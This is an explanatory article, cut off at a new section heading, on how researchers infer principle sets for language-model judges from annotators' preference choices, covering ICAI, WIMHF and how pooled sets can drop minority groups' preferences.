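# Inferring separate principle sets for groups of annotators and for individual users

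## How principles are inferred from recorded choices

Developers train and rank language models using people's choices between AI answers. An *annotator* (some papers write "rater") reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. The prompt, the two answers and the mark together make a *preference pair*. The pairs record what annotators chose but not why, and a dataset may hold tens of thousands of them, too many for anyone to read in search of a pattern.

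A *principle* is a one-sentence instruction to a judge for choosing between two answers, such as "select the more concise answer". A short list of principles is a *principle set*, which the literature calls a constitution. Since 2024, several research groups have used language models to infer principle sets from preference pairs, which record which of two answers a person chose. The pairs can come from everyone, which gives a *pooled set*; from one group, such as annotators born in the same region, which gives a *group set*; or from one person, which gives a *personal set*. These sets can differ considerably, and people disagree about which one a model should follow. Judging that disagreement requires knowing how a set is inferred from choices.

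### From written principles to inferred ones

The word "constitution" comes from work at the AI company Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be less harmful without any human labels for harm. They wrote 16 short principles by hand for each of two training stages. In the first stage, a model criticised its own answers using a randomly drawn principle and rewrote them, and the team trained on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model used the principles to make choices. It read a prompt, two answers and one random principle, and picked an answer. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The team trained a preference model (a network that scores answers) on 182,831 of these choices and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, then used reinforcement learning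 to train the assistant to earn high scores. Bai and colleagues admitted that they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them.

Anthropic still writes its principles rather than inferring them. *Claude's Constitution* credits many people and several Claude models as contributors. It runs to more than 10,000 words and gives reasons where the older version mostly listed principles, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter*. A halfway method uses recorded choices to help select among existing principles. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 185 principles from earlier constitutions, public input and psychology. They had a model judge 1,800 recorded conversations by each principle and checked how often it picked the answer that people had picked.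 Positive wordings ("most reliable") matched human choices better than negative ones ("least unreliable").

Full inference reverses Constitutional AI by deriving principles from choices. Two teams independently arrived at this idea, and the same name for it, in 2024. Kostolansky (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, a thesis at MIT, clustered similar preference pairs and then asked a language model for the principles behind each cluster. Kostolansky concluded that this failed because the pairs clustered by conversation topic rather than by what people preferred. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, instead asked for principles one pair at a time and then clustered the principles. Most later work builds on their version, known as ICAI, or uses it as a comparison.

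### The ICAI problem and its five steps

Findeis and colleagues state the problem as a search for the best short list:

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \{\,\mathrm{agreement}(p_o,\ p_M(c))\ \ \text{s.t.}\ \ |c| \le n\,\}$$

Here $c$ is a set of principles, $p_o$ is the original choices, and $p_M(c)$ is the choices that a language model $M$ makes on the same pairs when its prompt contains $c$. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match. The limit of $n$ principles is important because without it one could write a separate rule for every pair and explain nothing. The paper describes the task as lossy compression because a whole dataset of choices has to fit into a handful of sentences (five in most of the experiments).

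Searching every possible list of sentences is infeasible, so the ICAI algorithm approximates the answer in five steps. The example used here is a pair from the ICAI test data, whose prompt asks for a funny short story about a human and their pet. In answer A, a cat wins a game of hide and seek from the top of the refrigerator after knocking down a stack of plates. In answer B, a dog drags his owner through a park after a squirrel and ends up in a puddle. The recorded choice is A. The pair belongs to a set of 30 built from three known rules, one of which is "prefer cats over dogs", but the algorithm is given the choices without the rules.

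*Generation.* A language model reads the chosen and rejected stories and proposes rules, each of ten words or fewer, that might explain the choice. It is given two prompts, one of which asks specifically for rules that pick out bad answers, because a single prompt rarely produced rules for both good and bad answers in early trials. The paper does not list the raw proposals for this pair, but the finished sets for this dataset include "features a cat instead of a dog", "features a cat as the pet" and "involves a humorous pet-owner interaction". The Mr. Whiskers pair could have produced all three, so this example uses them as its candidates. It also includes an invented rule, "mentions falling plates", to show what happens to a rule that fits this story and no other.

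*Clustering.* The other 29 pairs also yield candidates, many of them near-duplicates. An embedding model turns each candidate into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for sentences that have similar meanings. A standard procedure called k-means then uses these numbers to sort the candidates into clusters. The two cat rules would most likely end up in the same cluster, and the rules about humour and plates in other clusters.

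*Sampling.* The algorithm keeps one principle from each cluster, at random. Suppose it keeps "features a cat as the pet".

The next step is to test the surviving principles. For each principle and each of the 30 pairs, a language model answers "A", "B" or "not relevant", and the algorithm compares these votes with the recorded choices. If the model reads the stories correctly, the cat principle gets ten correct votes on the ten pet pairs and "not relevant" on the twenty pairs about t-shirts and ice cream. The humour principle should do no better than chance, since both stories in each pair are meant to be funny. The plates principle gets one correct vote and, presumably, 29 "not relevant" answers.

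In the *filtering* step, the algorithm drops principles that do not help to reproduce the choices. By default it also drops any principle relevant to less than 10% of the pairs, which on this dataset means fewer than three, so the plate principle is removed. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top $n$. An optional last round of clustering keeps the final list varied. The cat principle scores +10 and easily stays on the list. The humour principle should score around zero, but it appears in one of the published sets. The scores depend on a model's reading of very few pairs, and a list of five has room for weak principles when only three rules underlie the data.

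Two measures from the testing step recur throughout this literature. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, define the *coverage* of a principle as the share of pairs to which it applies, and its *accuracy* as the share of those pairs on which it points to the answer that the annotator chose. Findeis and colleagues call coverage "relevance". With $N$ pairs, coverage $k$ and accuracy $a$, the ICAI ranking score works out as

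$$\text{correct} - \text{incorrect} = N\,k\,(2a - 1)$$

so a principle can rank high by being right often or by applying almost everywhere. Take two principles that the ICAI team tested on several datasets, one favouring overly lengthy answers and one favouring numbered lists. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, the length principle has 80.4% coverage and 52.2% accuracy, which gives a score of about +23. The list principle covers only 12.2% of pairs but is right on 73.4% of them, for about +37. On 5,115 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models on prompts of their own, the order flips: about +705 for length and +573 for lists. The same two sentences change places when the choices come from other people answering other prompts.

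The ICAI problem is to find the best *set* of principles, but the algorithm scores each principle separately, so two principles that are right about the same pairs both get full credit. Clifford and colleagues therefore build their sets by adding one principle at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the accuracy of the whole set.

### Can the method recover rules that a model would not follow by itself?

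To test a finished set of principles, ICAI gives it to a language model, which chooses between the two answers in each pair. The model is instructed to follow the principles where they apply and otherwise to choose at random. The share of recorded choices that it reproduces is the *reconstruction accuracy*. The *executor* is the model or rule that applies the principles to reach a choice. ICAI uses a language model, but a fixed rule such as a majority vote over the principles also works. Reconstruction accuracy always measures the principles and the executor together.

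High reconstruction accuracy on ordinary data may not come from the list of principles. Language models have already learned from human preferences, so a judge with no list will agree with most annotators most of the time. Findeis and colleagues therefore built three small datasets, each with three rules and ten pairs per rule. The first follows rules that the model should neither favour nor disfavour, the second follows rules that it already favours, and the third reverses those favoured rules. The executor was GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old at the time, and the figures are averages over six runs.

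| Rules behind the choices | Judge without principles | Judge with inferred set | Inferred set without testing and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon over raspberry | 38% | 87% | 52% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite answers | 100% | 92% | 69% |
| The reverse: false, useless and rude answers | 0% | 84% | 31% |

In the bottom row, the model disagreed with every recorded choice when it had no principles to follow. With five inferred sentences in its prompt, it reproduced 84% of the choices. The sentences are recognisable descriptions of the hidden rules, such as a preference for the response that "lacks enthusiasm" or "provides inaccurate information". In the middle row, the list made the results slightly worse, because the model's own judgement was already perfect and the list gave it a cruder summary to follow. The last column shows that a language model's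 first guesses about why somebody chose an answer are not worth much until the algorithm has checked them against the other choices.

The number of principles also matters. On the cats-and-colours data, one principle reached 52%, three reached 75%, five reached 87% and ten reached 90%. Three rules generated the data, but the algorithm rarely finds exactly the right three sentences, so allowing a few extra principles helps.

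The table calls for caution because the researchers tested the sets on the same 30 pairs they had inferred them from, and so few pairs are easy to fit. A small reward model tuned on the same data scored 100% on all three datasets. The researchers also ran a stricter check on AlpacaEval, where four annotators had judged each pair. They reversed all the choices, inferred sets from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a list and 66% with one. With 324 pairs for inference and 324 for testing, the figures were 34% and 61%. So the method can recover rules that contradict a model's default judgments, even when tested on unseen pairs, though less completely than the table suggests. However, inverting GPT-4o's verdicts would have given 72% on the smaller test. The model applying the list must also be capable enough to follow it. GPT-3.5-Turbo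 agreed with only 39% of the reversed choices when given the same lists.

The second reason is that one of the published sets contradicts a stated rule. The rule was to prefer green over blue, but the best-scoring set for that dataset contains two principles that favour blue. That set reproduced 29 of the 30 choices, which would hardly be possible if ten of the choices had rewarded green. Probably the paper's description reverses the colours and the method found the preference that was actually in the data, which is the purpose of inferring principles.

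Reconstruction accuracy is lower on real choices that nobody has reversed. Clifford and colleagues ran ICAI with six models on three datasets and found an average accuracy of 64.5% on pairs not used to infer the principles, where chance would give 50%. Their improved version, which discards weak candidate principles early and has the model rewrite middling ones based on where they succeed and fail, reached 65.5%. A short list of principles therefore captures a real but limited part of how annotators choose, and even a good fit does not prove that the annotators had those principles in mind.

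### A second route: find the differences first

ICAI begins with a language model's guess about a single choice. The main alternative, WIMHF (*What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), first identifies how the answers in a dataset differ and uses the choices only at the end. It relies on sparse dictionary learning, a family of techniques that Kostolansky had suggested among other remedies after clustering failed.

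WIMHF first converts the text of each answer into an embedding, in this case a list of 1,536 numbers. Subtracting the embedding of answer B from that of answer A gives a numerical record of how the two differ, but a person can't read it. WIMHF therefore trains a *sparse autoencoder* on these differences, a small network that learns to rebuild each difference from a limited set of features, using only a few at a time. There are 32 features per dataset, and on average four are active for any pair. This constraint encourages each feature to capture one recognisable contrast, such as whether an answer uses emojis. The feature's sign shows which answer has more of the trait.

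At this point the features are still numbers. To name a feature, a language model reads five pairs on which that feature is especially strong and describes what distinguishes the two answers. Another model then reads 300 further pairs and marks which answer fits the description better. The description is kept only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's actual values.

The last step brings in the choices. For each feature $z_j$ the authors fit a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes:

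$$\Pr(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count between the answers. The model includes word count because annotators in many datasets favour longer answers, and without it every trait that tends to occur in longer answers would look popular. The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the trait is associated with being chosen, in either direction. On Chatbot Arena, formatting with headings, lists and bold type raises an answer's predicted chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing the user's request lowers it by 31. Such results are easy to rewrite as principles ("select the response that uses headings and lists"), and unlike an ICAI list, they include an estimate of how much each principle counts.

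Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF and ICAI on five datasets, taking the top ten features or principles from each method per dataset. Of WIMHF's 50 features, 43 made a statistically significant contribution to predicting choices, against 28 of ICAI's 50 principles. ICAI missed the dislike of refusals on Chatbot Arena, and its principles tended to be general, such as answering the question directly and specifically. Movva and colleagues invented WIMHF, and their comparison favors features that do not overlap, which the training of a sparse autoencoder encourages. But when they put both methods' results into one regression, 34 WIMHF features and 21 ICAI principles were still significant, so neither method makes the other redundant.

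### What a dataset can measure and what its annotators express

Because WIMHF looks at the answers before the choices, it separates a dataset's *measurable* preferences from its *expressed* preferences, which ICAI does not distinguish. The measurable preferences are the ways in which the two answers in a pair differ. The expressed preferences are the differences that predict which answer people chose. If both answers in every pair are equally secular, the choices cannot reveal whether an annotator would prefer a religious one. That preference will be missing from any principle set inferred from the data, even if it is strong and widely held.

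Annotators for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. Movva and colleagues found that the answers in PRISM differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the subject at all, for example by giving substantive information about abortion or declining to. In Community Alignment the answers differ in content: one talks about the environment and another about practical steps, or one is optimistic and another critical. This is probably because PRISM drew its answers from 21 different language models, while Community Alignment told a single model to write four answers with diverse values. PRISM annotators could show a dislike of evasive answers, and many did, since declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic lowers an answer's predicted chance of being chosen in that dataset by 14 points. They had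 much less opportunity to show which values an answer should favour once the model engaged with the subject.

### Whose choices go in

The original choices $p_o$ in the ICAI formula can come from all annotators, only those under thirty, or a single person, and the five steps stay the same. WIMHF can also be used this way. Only its last step uses the choices, so a researcher can keep the features and fit new coefficients for any subset of annotators. Findeis and colleagues tried inferring separate principle sets on a small scale, for two regional groups and for two individual users. Whether this is possible usually depends on the data, because separate sets need *disaggregated* data, which record which annotator, or at least which kind of annotator, made each choice.

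The three datasets that matter most here all record something about who made each choice. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations with 1,396 annotators from many countries, largely on contested topics, and links choices to facts about the annotator such as region of birth. Chatbot Arena has released 33,000 choices by anonymous visitors, and researchers can tell which choices came from the same visitor. Community Alignment keeps an identifier for each annotator, along with self-reported country, age, gender, education and politics.

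The number of choices available for inferring principles drops quickly from groups to individuals. PRISM averages fewer than six conversations per annotator, and the two Chatbot Arena users whom the ICAI team studied had made 9 and 12 choices. Some Community Alignment annotators, however, made 200 or more. Other datasets lose information about individuals before inference starts. For the AlpacaEval test, Findeis and colleagues first reduced the four annotators' choices on each pair to a majority vote, breaking ties at random, so when three annotators agreed, the fourth had no influence on the principles.

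## What a single pooled set leaves out

On AlpacaEval, the majority vote discarded dissenting annotators' choices before inference began. Even when every choice goes into the algorithm, pooling can lose those annotators' principles, because the ICAI filter scores each principle on all the pairs together. A principle that fits one group well may drop out because other annotators' choices contradict it, because it applies to too few pairs, or because higher-scoring principles fill the list.

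### A minority that wants the opposite

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 preference pairs, each with one clearly longer answer. A majority group made 800 of the choices and picked the shorter answer 75% of the time. A minority made the other 200 and picked the longer answer 90% of the time. Both groups' choices generate candidate principles, so "prefer the shorter answer" and "prefer the longer answer" both reach the testing step, with these results:

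| Choices | "Prefer shorter" is right on | "Prefer longer" is right on |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (800) | 600 | 200 |
| Minority (200) | 20 | 180 |
| All (1,000) | 620 | 380 |
| Correct minus incorrect | +240 | −240 |

"Prefer shorter" correctly predicts 62% of all choices and goes on the list. "Prefer longer" has a negative score, so the filter drops it, even though it fits the minority's choices better than "prefer shorter" fits the majority's.

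An executor that applies the pooled set without error reproduces 75% of the majority's choices but only 10% of the minority's, far below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Separate sets would reproduce 75% of the majority's choices and 90% of the minority's, which raises the overall share from 62% to 78%. The whole improvement comes from the minority's choices, since the majority's figure is the same either way.

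This can happen even when the minority is large. If its share of the choices is $s$, "prefer shorter" is right on $0.75 - 0.65s$ of them, which stays above one half until $s$ reaches about 38%. At that point both principles score zero and neither helps to reproduce the choices. The pooled list would then contain nothing about length, and a reader might conclude that annotators didn't care about it, even though nearly all of them did.

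The 62% is also ambiguous. The scores would be exactly the same if every annotator picked the shorter answer 62% of the time. Without a record of who made each choice, a mild preference that everyone shares is indistinguishable from two strong, opposing preferences that partly cancel.

Findeis and colleagues report something similar for PRISM, with the lengths reversed. The principle favouring the "more concise and structured" answer applied to 94.6% of 7,490 pairs and matched the annotators' choice in only 42.7% of those. Its score was about −1,030, so a pooled set would leave it out. But when they ran ICAI on choices by annotators born in one region, the resulting sets favoured conciseness. The evidence is thin because it rests on 30 pairs, in all of which these annotators had preferred an answer from one model, Mistral-7b. It shows that a principle with a very poor pooled score can fit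 a subset of the data, but it does not show how people from that region choose in general.

### Principles that apply to few pairs

Pooling can also remove a minority's principle that nobody disputes. Suppose the minority's annotators often ask for recipes and prefer the ones without meat, while the majority never asks about cooking. "Prefer the recipe without meat" then applies to 60 pairs, or 6% of the dataset. This is below ICAI's default threshold of 10%, so the filter drops the principle however accurate it is. In the minority's own data, the same principle applies to 60 of 200 pairs, or 30%, and passes the filter.

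When a principle applies only to one group's pairs, its pooled coverage is its coverage within the group multiplied by the group's share of the data. If a group has 20% of the pairs, such a principle must apply to half of the group's pairs to reach the 10% threshold. If a group has less than 10% of the pairs, no such principle can reach the threshold.

The coverage threshold does special harm to a minority group only if the groups ask about different things, which is plausible in PRISM and Chatbot Arena, where annotators write their own prompts. If everyone judges the same pairs, a principle has the same coverage in the minority's data as in the pool.

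Low coverage is common. Clifford and colleagues ran standard ICAI with six models on three datasets and selected 30 principles each time, without relying on the 10% rule. In 16 of the 18 runs, the median principle applied to less than 10% of the training pairs. Many of these principles were probably worthless. In one AlpacaEval run, the median coverage was 0.4%, or about two of the 520 training pairs, and the median accuracy was 100% in training but just under 60% on unseen pairs. A coverage threshold can remove rules that fit two choices by luck, but it can also remove rules that matter a great deal to a small group.

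A lower threshold helps somewhat. ICAI+, the improved method that Clifford and colleagues propose, requires only 2% or 4% coverage, so the recipe principle would pass. However, its early filter tests each candidate on at most 100 pairs, so a principle with 6% coverage is judged on about six choices. If all the pairs came from the minority, the same test would include about 30 relevant choices.

### A list with too few places

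Even a principle that clears the threshold can be left off the list, which usually has five principles. If the recipe principle is right on 54 of its 60 pairs, it scores +48. A principle that applies to 400 of the majority's pairs and is right on only 60% of them scores +80. Five principles like that would fill the list, although each is much less accurate on the pairs it covers. In the minority's own set, the recipe principle would probably come second, after "prefer longer" with +160.

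The five selected principles may also be near-duplicates, because ICAI scores each one separately. Clifford and colleagues list the ten principles with the highest ICAI scores in one AlpacaEval run of ICAI+, and five of them favor specific details or concrete examples in slightly different words. ICAI's optional last round of clustering removes some of this repetition. The greedy method of Clifford and colleagues, which adds one principle at a time, avoids more of it, because a near-duplicate rarely makes the whole list more accurate. That gives a narrow principle a better chance of being selected. It doesn't help "prefer longer" in the first example, because adding a principle that is wrong on 62% of all choices can't raise overall accuracy.

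Overall accuracy is a poor guide to what a list has left out. With a majority vote over the ICAI+ principles as executor, greedy selection reproduced 65.8% of unseen choices and selection by ICAI's score reproduced 65.9%, although the lists selected by ICAI's score were much more repetitive. Lengthening the list doesn't fully solve the problem. Clifford and colleagues settled on 30 principles because accuracy barely improved beyond 20 to 30, and on Chatbot Arena it fell because weaker principles began to outvote better ones. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that finding social and cultural biases would take more data, more candidates, and a look beyond the top principles to ones that predict well only for certain subsets.

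### How much real annotators disagree

The 80/20 split is invented, and pooling would matter little if real annotators mostly wanted the same things. Community Alignment offers a good test of whether they do, because many of its annotators made enough choices for researchers to study each person separately.

In that dataset, Movva and colleagues found that writing in paragraphs instead of a list lowers an answer's predicted chance of being chosen by 48 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature they found. The feature occurs in 16% of pairs, enough to pass ICAI's threshold. A pooled set would almost certainly include a principle favoring lists. Yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs.

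They reached this estimate with a *random-slopes model*. The ordinary WIMHF regression has one coefficient per feature, which describes all annotators at once. The random-slopes version gives each annotator $a$ a separate coefficient, or slope, for each feature $j$:

$$\Pr(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_{j,a}\, z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta), \qquad \beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j,\ \tau_j^2)$$

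The second part of the formula is an assumption that the slopes follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. Its centre, $\beta_j$, is the average annotator's preference. Its standard deviation, the spread parameter $\tau_j$, measures how much annotators differ about the feature. If $\tau_j$ were zero, everyone would respond to the feature in the same way, and one coefficient would be enough.

Real disagreement between annotators is hard to separate from chance. Even if all annotators had identical preferences, slopes estimated from a limited number of choices would differ somewhat. Movva and colleagues therefore first fitted a regression for each annotator, which gives a slope and a standard error measuring its uncertainty. They then estimated how much the slopes vary beyond what the standard errors would produce. As a check, they repeated the estimates with a second statistical method and on separate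 halves of the annotators, and the results were strongly correlated. The check used only annotators with at least 200 recorded choices, who may not be typical.

The table shows the four features on which annotators differ most and one of those on which they differ least. The last column, calculated from the mean and the spread, is the share of the normal curve on the opposite side of zero from the mean.

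| Feature of the answer | Mean slope | Spread | Annotators on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs, not an itemised list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Emphasis on environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Concrete, practical suggestions | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| No economic or financial framing | +0.07 | 0.08 | 19% |

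The 19% for paragraphs is close to the 18% that Movva and colleagues report, and rounding could explain the difference. Paragraphs are the most divisive feature, with almost twice the spread of any other. The practical-suggestions feature has about the same spread as sustainability, but its average is so far from zero that almost nobody has the opposite preference.

The share of dissenters isn't enough to judge the loss. Financial framing, in the last row, also puts 19% of annotators on the other side, but hardly any of them feel strongly about it. For paragraphs, an annotator two spreads from the average in the dissenting direction has a slope of +0.47, so a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature multiplies their odds of choosing an answer by 1.6, compared with 0.69 for the average annotator. For financial framing, an annotator equally far from the average in the dissenting direction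 has a slope of −0.09, which lowers the odds by only 9%. A pooled principle about lists therefore gives some people answers they clearly dislike, while one about financial framing would make little difference to anyone.

These figures depend on a normal curve, which the model assumes but doesn't test. A spread of 0.42 could come from two distinct groups or from a gradual range of tastes, which would need different remedies. Separate tests showed that the preference about paragraphs varies with age, education and gender, though the published significance levels don't measure how large those differences are. The same slopes can also be used to personalise a model, by learning a person's own weight for a feature.

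### Datasets that reward opposite things

Developers often combine several preference datasets to train a model, which is pooling on a larger scale. To see whether the datasets agree, Movva and colleagues chose features general enough to occur in several of them. A language model marked which answer showed more of each feature in 10,000 random pairs per dataset. The researchers then estimated how each feature affected people's choices, controlling for length as before.

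Some features raise an answer's predicted chance of winning in one dataset and lower it in another. Flippant jokes help on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF, a collection of choices about helpfulness and harmlessness from Anthropic. Arena users strongly prefer an informal tone, while PRISM annotators' dislike of it is the largest effect among the features compared. Reddit users favour answers that take a critical stance and stress negative consequences, and Community Alignment annotators reject them. Arena users tend to vote against refusals, while HH-RLHF annotators tend to favour refusing violent or illegal requests. Reddit and Arena are generally on one side of these differences, and HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment are on the other.

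If a developer merges Arena with PRISM, one dataset adds votes for a principle about informal tone and the other adds votes against it. Whether the principle is kept then depends partly on how many pairs each dataset contributes, which is usually arbitrary. If the votes roughly balance, the principles inferred from the merged data may include none about tone.

The conflict doesn't have to come from different people. The Reddit data consist of comments by forum users, and the "choice" is the comment with at least twice as many upvotes. Someone could upvote a joke there and still want a sober answer from an assistant. Movva and colleagues also selected features they found interesting, so the comparison shows that datasets can conflict but not how often they do. The person inferring principles has the same problem whether the conflict comes from different people or different settings, because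 the pooled data omit something that affected the choices.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information *hidden context*. They proved that when it is present, the standard way of fitting a reward model ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other available answers, $\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_b p(a,b)$, where $p(a,b)$ is the share of choices that favour $a$ over $b$. The rule depends on how often people prefer an answer and largely ignores how much it matters to them. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave the grant out, which spares the majority a small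 inconvenience but deprives poorer students of information they need to afford college. They also proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Their theorems are about reward models, not lists of principles, but ICAI's score has a similar weakness because it counts votes without regard to what is at stake.

### When pooling loses nothing

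Pooling does no harm when the best list for everyone is also the best list for each group, even if the groups' preferences differ in strength. If the minority in the first example had picked the shorter answer 55% of the time instead of 10%, "prefer shorter" would be the right principle for both groups. An ICAI list has no weights, so separate sets would contain the same principle and do no better. Movva and colleagues found a shared preference of this kind in real data, with people consistently favouring direct, on-topic answers across the datasets they studied.

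A pooled set can even serve groups that want opposite things, as long as the prompt shows which one a person wants. If everyone who likes long answers asks for detail, a single principle such as "prefer the shorter answer unless the prompt asks for detail" works for both groups. ICAI+ often writes principles with exceptions like this, including a preference for specifics "except when the prompt requests brevity". But two people may type the same question and want different answers, and then no pooled principle can satisfy both.

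Random inconsistency is also fairly harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that pooled learning ranks answers by their average value if individual deviations from that average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. Tired or careless annotators might come close to meeting this condition, but a minority that likes long answers doesn't, because its deviations all favour long answers.

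Pooling sometimes gives better results. If a group has only 30 recorded choices, some of the principles the algorithm finds will fit those choices by chance. If the group's preferences are also close to everyone else's, a set inferred from thousands of pooled choices will probably describe those preferences better than a set inferred from the group's choices alone.

### Measuring the loss

The most direct measurement compares the two kinds of set on the same people. For a group $g$, let $c_g$ be the set inferred from its own choices and $c_{\text{pool}}$ the set inferred from everyone's, with the same number of principles. The loss from pooling is then

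$$L_g = \mathrm{RA}_g(c_g) - \mathrm{RA}_g(c_{\text{pool}})$$

where $\mathrm{RA}_g$ is the reconstruction accuracy on choices by the group that played no part in inferring either set. In the worked example, $L_g$ is 0 for the majority and 80 percentage points for the minority. The average, weighted by group size, is 16 points, which is the gap between 62% and 78%. Reporting only the average would hide who bears the loss.

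The pooled set usually rests on more data than a group's set, so for a fair comparison researchers should also infer a set from a random sample of everyone's choices that is as large as the group's. This separates the effect of whose choices were used from the effect of how many were used. Researchers should also keep the executor the same and repeat the runs, since language models are not fully consistent. Clifford and colleagues had the same model apply the same ICAI principles twice. Among the cases where it found the principle relevant in both runs, it favoured the same answer only about 80% of the time.

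Chance can also make an arbitrary grouping look meaningful. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), a study of polarised annotations, checks for this by comparing real groups with random ones of the same sizes. If men made 80 annotations and women 20, for example, it splits the same annotations at random into sets of 80 and 20. A similar test for principle sets could check whether men's and women's sets improve on the pooled set by more than the random groups' sets do. If they don't, dividing the data by gender has captured nothing useful about how people choose.

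The data are often the main obstacle. Measuring $L_g$ requires disaggregated data, and the result is much easier to interpret if different groups judged the same pairs. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares rankings based on different pools of annotators, had to leave out PRISM and HelpSteer2 for these reasons. Each PRISM conversation has one participant, so no two people judge the same pair, and a difference between two groups' sets may reflect what they asked as well as what they prefer. HelpSteer2 contains averaged scores and no annotator identities. In MultiPref, one of the exceptions, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of the 10,461 comparisons. Datasets with several judgments per item typically have only three to five, as *Are we chasing ghosts?* points out. Five annotators divided between two groups split three to two at best, so the comparison has to combine many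 items.

DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, avoids that problem because 123 people each rated all 350 of its chatbot conversations. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) used it in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* to look for what a majority vote leaves out. The raters judged single conversations safe or unsafe instead of choosing between two answers, but the pooling problem is the same. The researchers labelled each conversation with simple concepts, such as "model: changing the subject", and learned rules that combine these concepts to predict an unsafe rating. They did this once for the majority vote of all raters and once for the majority vote within each demographic group.

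To measure the loss, they took the conversations that a group called unsafe and the overall majority called safe. They counted how many of these the group's own rules caught but the rules it shared with the overall majority missed. Most groups had rules of their own that caught some of these conversations. The groups' own rules explained fewer such disagreements for Gen Z raters, women, white raters and people with a college degree, who were the largest groups in their categories. As in the worked example, pooling loses the least information about the views of the people who dominate the pool.

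A comparison between two age groups gives an example of such a rule. In one conversation, the user claims that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replies kindly about the wonders of nature and asks about Mount Everest. The Millennial raters' rules flagged this combination of a false claim, a kind reply and a change of subject, while raters from Generation X and older were more likely to accept the reply.

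The method finds only part of what a pooled set leaves out. Its rules can mark a conversation unsafe but never safe, so it can't find cases where the majority is stricter than a group. Each group's label is also a majority vote, which hides disagreement within the group just as the overall vote hides disagreement between groups.

Researchers can estimate how much hidden context a dataset contains even when nobody recorded the annotators' identities. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. From these ranges they calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the text of the answers explains, and attributed the rest to hidden context. On HH-RLHF, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness choices and 0.77 for the harmlessness choices, but 0.53 when the researchers combined the two without labeling which was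 which. The drop shows that the combined data contain conflicting standards, but not who holds them or which of their principles a single set would leave out. Careless choices can also lower $r^2$. A low value is therefore mainly a reason to collect the missing information before inferring a single set.

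## The case for one shared set, drawn up more fairly

A pooled set leaves some principles out because of how an algorithm scores and selects them. A developer can change the scoring and selection and still produce one list. Since 2023, researchers have tried asking people for principles directly, counting agreement group by group, and reserving places on the list for views that fewer people share. These changes are worthwhile only if a single list does something that separate lists can't.

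### What one list is good for

Everyone can read a single list and object to it. Anthropic's policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) points out that a developer who trains a model on written principles can disclose the model's values in plain language. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), an essay that compares AI models to judges, adds that the public can debate such principles but can hardly debate the separate choices of thousands of annotators. Both compare written principles with raw feedback, but much the same applies to one list and many, because nobody could read a million personal lists, even in plain language.

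A shared, published list also lets outsiders hold the developer to its stated principles. If the list requires balanced information and the model campaigns for one party, anyone can point out the mismatch. With separate sets, the developer could reply that the model was following that user's principles. But this check is limited. Caputo concedes that words like "fair" leave much of the interpretation to the model, and researchers who trained a model on publicly chosen principles had no direct measure of whether it followed them.

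Caputo's other argument is that language models need safeguards for minorities, because they tend to reproduce whatever view dominates their training data. Such safeguards are central to constitutional law, which prevents majorities from overriding certain rights. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that judges should mostly respect majority opinion, but much less so when basic rights are at stake. Caputo proposes a set of *meta-principles*, higher rules for how a model should balance its other principles when they conflict, which would include protection for minority rights.

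Separate sets can't easily protect a minority from the output of other people's assistants. A minority's own set gives its members an assistant that suits them but doesn't affect the assistants other people use. If some users' choices favor demeaning jokes about a religious group, those jokes can harm the group's members whatever their own set contains. A rule that applies to everyone's assistant would cover that case.

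But Caputo's argument is for a shared set with particular contents. Inferring principles from pooled choices favours the majority, so it is unlikely to produce those contents. Anyone who wants a shared set for Caputo's reason therefore needs a different way to draw it up.

### Counting agreement group by group

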